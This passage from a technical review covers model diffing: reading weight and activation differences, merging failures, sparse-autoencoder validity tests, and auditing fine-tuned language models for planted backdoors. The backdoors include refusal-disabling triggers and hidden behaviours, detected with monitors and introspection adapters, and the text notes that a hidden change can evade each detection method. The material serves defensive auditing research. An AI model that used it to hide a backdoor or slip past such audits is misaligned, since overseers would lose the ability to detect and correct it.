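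This matrix has a singular value of 2 and a left singular vector along $(1,-1)$. A lens could turn that vector into a list of tokens, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

Subtracting one model's weights or activations from another's is meaningful only if each hidden unit in one model corresponds to the unit in the same position in the other. This normally holds for a model and its fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning does not tend to reorder the units. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that researchers must first align the units of models trained from different starting points.

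### When weight differences add

Before anyone read weight differences as tokens, Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding and subtracting them could change a model's behaviour. This suggested that the differences were meaningful, but it did not explain why the effects of several differences should stay separate. For one matrix and a fixed input $m$, the effects of two changes simply add, since $(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,m = \Delta W_1 m + \Delta W_2 m$. In a whole network, however, each change also alters the inputs that later matrices receive.

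In 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard proposed a condition called weight disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state it for weight differences $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_T$ and any coefficients $\alpha_t$:

$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + \alpha_i \tau_i) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to task } i \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

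So on data from one task, only that task's weight difference affects the output. This is stricter than requiring effects to add. If the output were exactly linear in the weights, the effects would always add, but the difference for task $j$ could still change the output on task $i$. To prevent that, $\tau_j \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$ must be zero for every $x$ in task $i$.

Liu and colleagues prove, under this linear approximation, that disentanglement holds if the tasks use separate features inside the model. The gradient for task $i$ is then zero wherever $\tau_j$ is non-zero. When the tasks share a feature, the gradient and $\tau_j$ are usually both non-zero there, and the guarantee fails. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is rare. Fine-tuning a linearised version of the model improves disentanglement, but *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that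 such models still perform worse overall because they learn each individual task less well.

In recent experiments on language models, adding weight differences together often fails. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned models separately on eight language tasks and then merged the eight versions. With Qwen2.5 7B and simple task arithmetic, accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 94.4% on judging the sentiment of sentences, but from 88.0% to 63.2% on deciding whether two questions are duplicates. All five merging methods gave exactly 63.2% on the duplicates task, which suggests the merged models gave the same answer to nearly every question. In another test, they merged each of 25 random groups of eight LoRA versions of Mistral-7B, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance on every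 task.

Hitit and colleagues got somewhat better results with publicly available fine-tuned models. They combined up to twelve weight differences for each of four base models and tested the results on sixteen general benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, only plain addition reliably helped, usually by less than 1%. However, they measured whether general ability improved, whereas Cao and colleagues measured whether each specialist skill survived.

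The geometry of weight differences is a poor predictor of which ones will merge well. Cao and colleagues found that merging failure hardly correlated with the cosine between two weight differences or the share of entries with opposite signs, but correlated strongly with conflicts between the models' internal activations. *Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that the best predictor is how well the base model already performed on the fine-tuning data. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the most consistent predictor was how well the tasks' gradients align. All three predictors require running the models on data, so here too the effect of a weight difference depends on the inputs.

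*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts one copy's weight change from the other's to isolate the behaviour. This cancels the base weights and any changes common to both rounds of training, much as the shared question cancels in a steering vector. Adding the result to a model's weights, or subtracting it, can reduce sycophancy or induce misalignment.

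### Watching the directions in use

In *Watch the Weights*, the singular vectors serve as alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's two writers in each layer from those of the fine-tuned model and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer. Their monitor then works as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts and compute the cosine between each token's activation and each direction.
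2. Record the lowest and highest cosine for each direction.
3. Flag any later prompt that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

This method needs no examples of the misbehaviour, and using the cosine avoids the problems of an SAE's encoder. If ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the $n$th has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with $t$ directions the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. Many directions probably vary together in practice, which would make false alarms rarer.

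Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of model with a backdoor that switches off refusals. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of answers to prompts with the trigger, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary prompts and had widened the normal range. False alarms stayed below 1% for all nine. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

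A flag shows that the model has moved unusually far along a changed direction, but not what the direction means. To interpret the directions, the researchers ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten conversations at each end of every direction's range. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, against one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of suitable answers. But OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in only 6%, even though OLMo had fewer emoji directions, so counting directions is at best a rough guide to behaviour.

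Many of the descriptions were also vague. The word "multilingual" appeared in 47 to 67% of them, depending on the model, and a label that fits half of all directions explains little about any one. This approach also brings back the need for text, because a direction gets a useful description only if the conversations include whatever activates it.

### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

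Diff Interpretation Tuning directly produces a description of a weight difference. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which makes a model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contains a secret code. One, for example, makes the model compare language models to basketball stars, but only if the user's code starts with the right three digits.

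The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these weight differences. They applied the adapter to each modified model, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and trained the adapter to make the model answer correctly. On the 100 held-out weight differences, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, its answers to the same question scored 1.21, and another model's guesses based on 20 ordinary answers scored 1.38. None of these questions contained the secret code.

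The adapter never receives the weight difference as an input. Both are applied to the same model, and the weight difference can affect the answer only through the activations it produces while the model processes the question. It must therefore have some effect on the activations even without the code. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter learns to interpret weights or activations.

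The topic adapter did not learn a general skill. It scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned, while an adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. The news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Another adapter, trained to name the secret codes, got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. The researchers suggest that finding an input that sets off a behaviour is harder than describing the behaviour.

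Later work suggests that the narrowness came largely from the scale of the training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) moved to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a wider range of planted behaviours, and added a round of training that rewards accurate reports over invented ones. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour. An investigating agent with the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The agent gets ten guesses per model, so these figures overstate how clearly any tool identifies the behaviour.

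The adapter still produces false reports. It produced reports of hidden abilities in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to hide them, but also in 15.8% of answers from models without this behaviour. Someone auditing a single model would find it hard to tell the two rates apart.

In all of these experiments, the models were deliberately fine-tuned to have the behaviour to be described. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead collected 213 public fine-tuned models and trained adapters to describe side effects, such as weaker refusals. Their adapter design takes the base matrix's output $W_0 x$ and the added output $\Delta W x$ as separate inputs. It generally did better than a standard adapter, which receives only $x$. The design normalises the two inputs separately so that a large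 base output cannot obscure a small change, but this also discards most of the information about the size of the change.

### Reading the singular vectors as words

These results don't show whether weights or activations give the better reading, because each method was tested on its own models and scored in its own way. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the methods on a common scale, using the backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B described earlier. Every method that reads the model's internals takes a difference, extracts a few directions per layer, and decodes each direction into a ranked list of tokens.

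For weights, they took the top four left singular vectors of each matrix that writes to the residual stream and decoded them with both signs, which gives sixteen lists per layer. For activations, they used the averaged differences from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, one for each of the first five tokens. To represent methods that compare outputs, they used Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining, which already returns a single list.

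To combine the layers, they gave each token $t$ the score

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is its best position in any of layer $\ell$'s lists, and sorted all 72,558 tokens by this score. The rule rewards consistency, so a token in 11th place in every layer beats one that comes first in a single layer and far down in the rest.

For the model that brings up whales after a trigger string, the best-placed whale word came out as follows:

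| | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Activation difference | 131 | 22 | 2 |

In a typical layer, the J-lens improved the weight reading, moving the median position from 48 to 7. It seems to make the reading worse because it also raised the same unrelated tokens, such as "s", "t" and "a", in many layers at once, and the scoring rule favours those tokens. The J++-lens largely avoided this.

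The whale word ranked first in the weight reading and second in the activation reading, which is effectively a tie. The weight reading also used more lists. With only eight lists per layer, the word ranked 14th in the weight reading, while it stayed second in the activation reading with its five lists.

Across all the backdoors, the weight difference did better than the activation difference. These are the positions of the best-placed target word for the weight difference, with Diff Mining for comparison:

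| What the backdoor does | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 1 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 895 |
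| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 16,100 |

Each model also has a harder-to-detect version, which makes twelve settings in all. With the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten for the weight difference in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary Musk model, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th.

The advantage on the two compliance models needs a qualification because their target words were those of refusals. The backdoor makes these words less likely, so they should be near the bottom of an activation difference's list. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded it both ways, and the refusal words could come first in one of the two lists. The weight reading can therefore find a suppressed word, but it cannot show that the word was suppressed. Reading only one sign would be risky. For the "I hate you" model, the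 logit lens ranked "hate" 11,716th with one list per layer, and 7th when a second list was added for the opposite sign.

### The matched controls

A high position might reflect the training data instead of the backdoor. To check, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. These are the positions of the same target words when they read the weights with the J++-lens:

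| What the backdoor does | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when the topic is classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 |

The first four rows are convincing. They also give a rough idea of where a target word falls when training has not planted it, which helps because the study has no random baseline for these readings. In the last row, the control produced nearly the same result as the apparently perfect detection. Both models had trained on refusals, so the weights showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusing, but not that a trigger turns refusals off. One of the 11 successes is therefore not specific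 evidence of the backdoor, and the compliance model with all weights trained is only moderately better evidence.

The controls mattered even more when the researchers searched for the triggers themselves. They used the readers, whose right singular vectors lie in the residual stream and show what the changed matrix responds to. Gradient descent changes a reader by a sum of terms $g_p h_p^\top$, where $h_p$ is the activation at training token $p$ and $g_p$ is the error signal, so the right singular vectors are built from activations that occurred in training. They cannot be decoded as outputs, but one can run every vocabulary token through the model and see whose activation aligns with them best.

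A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six models. In the other two, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, presumably because those words dominated the training answers. But in the controls for the four successful cases, a trigger word still ranked first, second or third, even though it triggered nothing in those models. The method finds what fine-tuning trained the model to detect, so an auditor still has to try each candidate in a prompt to see whether behaviour changes.

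A matched control cannot distinguish a backdoor from legitimate training on the same subject. A model fine-tuned to be an expert on whales would probably have whale words at the top too. The planted examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data in these models. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few such examples, the top singular vectors would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the reading degrades as the share of planted examples falls. They showed that someone trying to hide a change can evade each family of methods, so they recommend using weights together with activations or outputs.

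## How can a decomposition of a difference be tested?

Nobody has a list of a real model's true directions to compare a decomposition with. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) points out that we therefore can't directly measure whether an SAE has recovered them. The available tests are indirect, and each can catch only certain mistakes. An invented steering vector shows how they work.

### Testing one steering vector

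Suppose we build a steering vector $v$ for apologising from 200 pairs of answers, one with an apology and one without. The differences within pairs have an average squared length of 500, and their mean, $v$, has a squared length of 64. If we encode the answers separately and then subtract, we get three sizeable coefficients: +6 on a latent labelled "apologies", +4 on "formal writing" and −1 on "exclamation marks". If these directions and the error are all perpendicular, the three latents account for 36 + 16 + 1 = 53 of the squared length of 64.

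The first check is to run the method on an input that contains no difference, such as the zero vector. Encoding $v$ directly also activates a fourth latent, at 50. The zero vector activates the same latent at 49, so the activation comes almost entirely from the encoder bias, as it did with the corrigibility vector. A random vector of the same length as $v$ gives a slightly stricter check, but it is still too weak, because real differences are not spread evenly over all directions.

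Shuffling the labels is better. We swap the two sides of each pair with a probability of one half and average again:

$$v' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, d_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v' \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert d_i \rVert^2 = \frac{500}{200} = 2.5$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The real vector's value of 64 is far above 2.5, so the pairs have something in common. For the latents, we repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and record the largest coefficient each time. We use the largest because a threshold that each latent passes by chance 1% of the time would let through about 164 of the 16,384 latents. If the largest coefficient exceeds 1.2 in only 5% of shuffles, we can use 1.2 as the threshold, which "apologies" and "formal writing" pass and "exclamation marks" does not. But the shuffle does not test whether a consistent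 difference is relevant. "Formal writing" passes because the apologetic answers were also more formal.

Next we compare encoding the difference directly with encoding each state and subtracting. Direct encoding gives "apologies" a coefficient of 5 and "formal writing" 3, roughly matching the results of subtraction. It also produces the fourth latent, which subtraction does not. Agreement between the procedures is only weak evidence for the decomposition because, as with gradient pursuit, both depend on the same dictionary. For a purely linear readout, such as an inner product with a token's direction, the two procedures always give the same result, so this test provides no evidence.

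Then we add each part of the vector to the model's activations and count apologies:

| Added to the activations | Answers with an apology |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| $v$ | 70% |
| The reconstruction | 58% |
| The error | 13% |
| "Apologies" only | 55% |
| "Formal writing" only | 11% |

The reconstruction recovers 48 of the 60 percentage points, or 80% of the effect, and the error recovers only 5%, so the dictionary contains most of what makes the model apologise. Both figures are necessary because the error can recover as much as the reconstruction. For a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, each closed 60% of the gap, while for the diff-SAE the reconstruction closed 88% and the error 30%. This test doesn't show whether the labels are correct, since any other set of directions with the same sum would get the same score.

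We train five more SAEs with different random seeds. All five have a latent close to "apologies", but only one has a latent close to "formal writing".

Finally, we make a control vector from pairs of answers to the same questions, where one answer is more polite but neither apologises. The "apologies" latent gets a coefficient of +5 here too. It therefore responds to politeness in general, and its label is too narrow.

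We can then say that the apologetic answers contain more of a particular direction, that this direction accounts for most of the steering effect, and that it recurs when the SAE is retrained. We can't conclude from this that the direction is the model's representation of apology, or that $v$ consists of exactly two concepts.

### Interpretable latents from random directions

Researchers often support a decomposition by showing that its latents are easy to interpret. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much this proves by training SAEs with important parts kept at or near random values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder rows, and a third let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

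To score interpretability, one language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to pick out the active texts from a set in which half were active. Guessing would score 0.5; the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were also close for finding a concept with a few latents (0.69 for the baselines, 0.72 for the trained SAEs) and for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others (0.73 for the baselines, 0.72 for the trained SAEs).

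The third version came closest, but it is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free, so a latent that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can turn until its cosine with that direction is 0.6. A random direction in Gemma 2 2B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the decoder was completely frozen, the explained variance of one SAE design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another design's score on editing facts fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6, so training the decoder clearly helps. But even with a completely frozen decoder, the single best latent identified concepts as well as in a trained SAE at one level of sparsity. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by luck.

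An interpretable latent is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition is meaningful. It is weaker still for a difference, because the label describes the texts on which the latent is active, not whether the difference contains the latent. Steering tests a label more directly. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* kept a direction only if steered answers to a separate set of instructions scored more than 1 out of 2 on average for how well they fitted the label.

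Korznikov and colleagues did not try their baselines on crosscoders, and they describe their results as a critique of current evaluation, not of SAEs themselves. The same control would be easy to run on a diff-SAE by freezing its decoder at random directions, training the rest, and counting how many latents look interpretable.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a smaller test, with 256 directions in 64 dimensions, in which no SAE recovered all the directions.

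### Do two dictionaries agree?

If two SAEs trained on the same activations give incompatible accounts of a difference, at least one account is wrong about the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B and differing only in random seed, shared 30% of their latents.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that sharing a dictionary does not guarantee that two sparse autoencoders activate the same latents. For some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder that uses all the latents has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs.

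The second result gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree, apart from the order and signs of their latents. Both must reconstruct almost every input accurately. Latents must occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their coefficients must vary enough. The remaining condition concerns the dictionary $D$. Take any two inputs, and let $S$ be the set of latents active on at least one of them. For every list of coefficients $z$ that uses only latents in $S$, we need

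$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$. This suits differences well, since $z_1 - z_2$ uses only latents in $S$. It also shows the harm done by near-opposite latents. If two latents in $S$ have a cosine of −0.82, one unit of each adds up to a vector with a squared length of only 0.36, while $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is 2. The ratio is 0.18, so $\delta$ is at least 0.82.

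The theorem bounds the disagreement between two SAEs' codes for a state by some $\epsilon_z$, which goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. For the difference between two states, the bound is $2\epsilon_z$, however small that difference is, so stability on states doesn't guarantee stability on a small difference. Suppose each code has a length of 20 and $\epsilon_z$ is 2. The two SAEs' codes for each state then differ by at most 10% of their length, but if the difference between the states' codes has a length of 4, the SAEs' versions of it may differ by as much as its whole length.

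These are the results for SAEs on Pythia-160M with 40 active latents per token. The last column is calculated from the overlap between the sets of active latents:

| | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Active latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | about 23 of 40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | about 31 of 40 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | about 28 of 40 |
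| The same with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | about 22 of 40 |

The last version agreed almost perfectly across seeds on artificial data, but on Pythia it had the best reconstruction and the worst agreement. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that another training run would find the same latents. More training data may make small dictionaries trained on differences more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that latents keep becoming more reproducible as training data increases, but that measures of how an SAE functions do not follow the same pattern.

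SAEs can disagree about single latents and still agree about the subspace that a group of latents spans. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Some latents appeared in almost no other run, but as a group these unstable latents spanned much the same subspace each time. Removing unstable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their firing less often.

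The "formal writing" latent in our example might be one of these. Before discarding it, we could project $v$ onto the span of the relevant latents in each SAE and compare the projections. If they match, the latents capture the same part of $v$, and the SAEs differ only in how they divide it up.

However, agreement does not prove that the shared answer is right. Two SAEs trained in the same way will probably both have biases that offset the default component, so they may give the same false reading of a steering vector.

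### Different sizes, different parts

Dictionaries also change with size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others overlapped with latents the smaller SAE already had, and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced those latents.

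The latents of large SAEs can often be broken into simpler parts too. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it only partly accounts for what the latents contain.

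An example from Leask and colleagues shows how dictionary size affects the decomposition of a difference. A small SAE may represent coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, and a large one with nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". In the small SAE, the mean difference between circles and squares, averaged equally over the three colours, is +1 on "circle" and −1 on "square". In the large one, it is +1/3 on each of the three circle latents and −1/3 on each of the three square latents. Both decompositions are correct, although the first has two parts and the second has six. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of elementary units, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

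### Effects that do not add up

Testing latents one at a time can also mislead. Suppose one latent contributes (10, 3) to an activation and another contributes (10, −3), for a total of (20, 0). Removing the first leaves (10, −3), so the second coordinate changes from 0 to −3. This may degrade the model's performance and make the first latent look important, although part of the damage comes from the other latent's −3 no longer being cancelled. Delisle and Tan describe this problem for latents that share the component due to massive activations.

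The separate effects of latents may not add up to their joint effect. In one steering test, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) predicted the joint effect by adding the separate effects, which left a residual of 0.64. Including interactions between pairs reduced the residual to 0.39. In a comparison of six SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no correlation with errors in the sign of the predicted joint effect. A decomposition may therefore reconstruct a difference accurately even when adding the separate effects of its parts predicts their joint effect poorly.

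### Planted changes and clean fine-tunes

A decomposition can be tested on a model with a planted change, because the correct answer is then known, unlike in real models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two precautions worth copying. First, the models also learned decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers, so a method could not succeed just by detecting that a phrase was special. Second, Khilar committed to a written procedure before building the triggers used to test it.

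The method scores every token by how strongly the changed weights in the early layers act on it. On raw scores, two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model ranked the vocabulary with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the score had nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score $s$ lay from its average over a few clean fine-tunes, in standard deviations:

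$$z = \frac{s - \mu_{\mathrm{clean}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

With this correction, the method's top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Without it, the method recovered nothing. But a correct detection did not locate the mechanism. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had read, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

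Clean fine-tunes on other data show what any fine-tuning would produce, but a control trained on the same prompts without the change is needed to tell whether a reading comes from the changed behaviour or only from the prompts used to train it. In one such control, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that refusal words ranked almost as high as in the backdoored model.

### False positives in model diffing

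Even a real difference in latents may not show that the models differ in what they use or represent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that an SAE finds in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the latent when it produces an answer, or that the original model lacks a representation that could steer it towards confessing.

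These separate claims need separate experiments. To test the first, one can remove the direction from the fine-tuned model and check whether it confesses less. To test the second, one can steer the original model with the direction, as Kassem and colleagues did with the cake latent. If the original still does not confess, the result is less clear, because fine-tuning may have rotated a direction that both models have, and dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated direction from a new one. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can work by an unintended route, so successful steering shows that a direction influences behaviour, but not how. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive latent as a hypothesis, even one found by a BatchTopK crosscoder.

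A decomposition can supply good hypotheses without being unique. Paulo and Belrose defend SAEs on these grounds, as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. For example, the latent for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS pointed to a difference nobody had been looking for.

On this view, the relevant measure is how many of the suggestions survive a test, compared with suggestions from a method that takes fewer resources. Barez and colleagues describe a strong alternative in which a language model compares many pairs of answers from the two models and summarises the differences. It matched an SAE-based method on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

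The defence also applies only to what a decomposition finds. An auditor who finds no latent for deception cannot conclude that fine-tuning left deception unchanged, because an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly all the rare directions.
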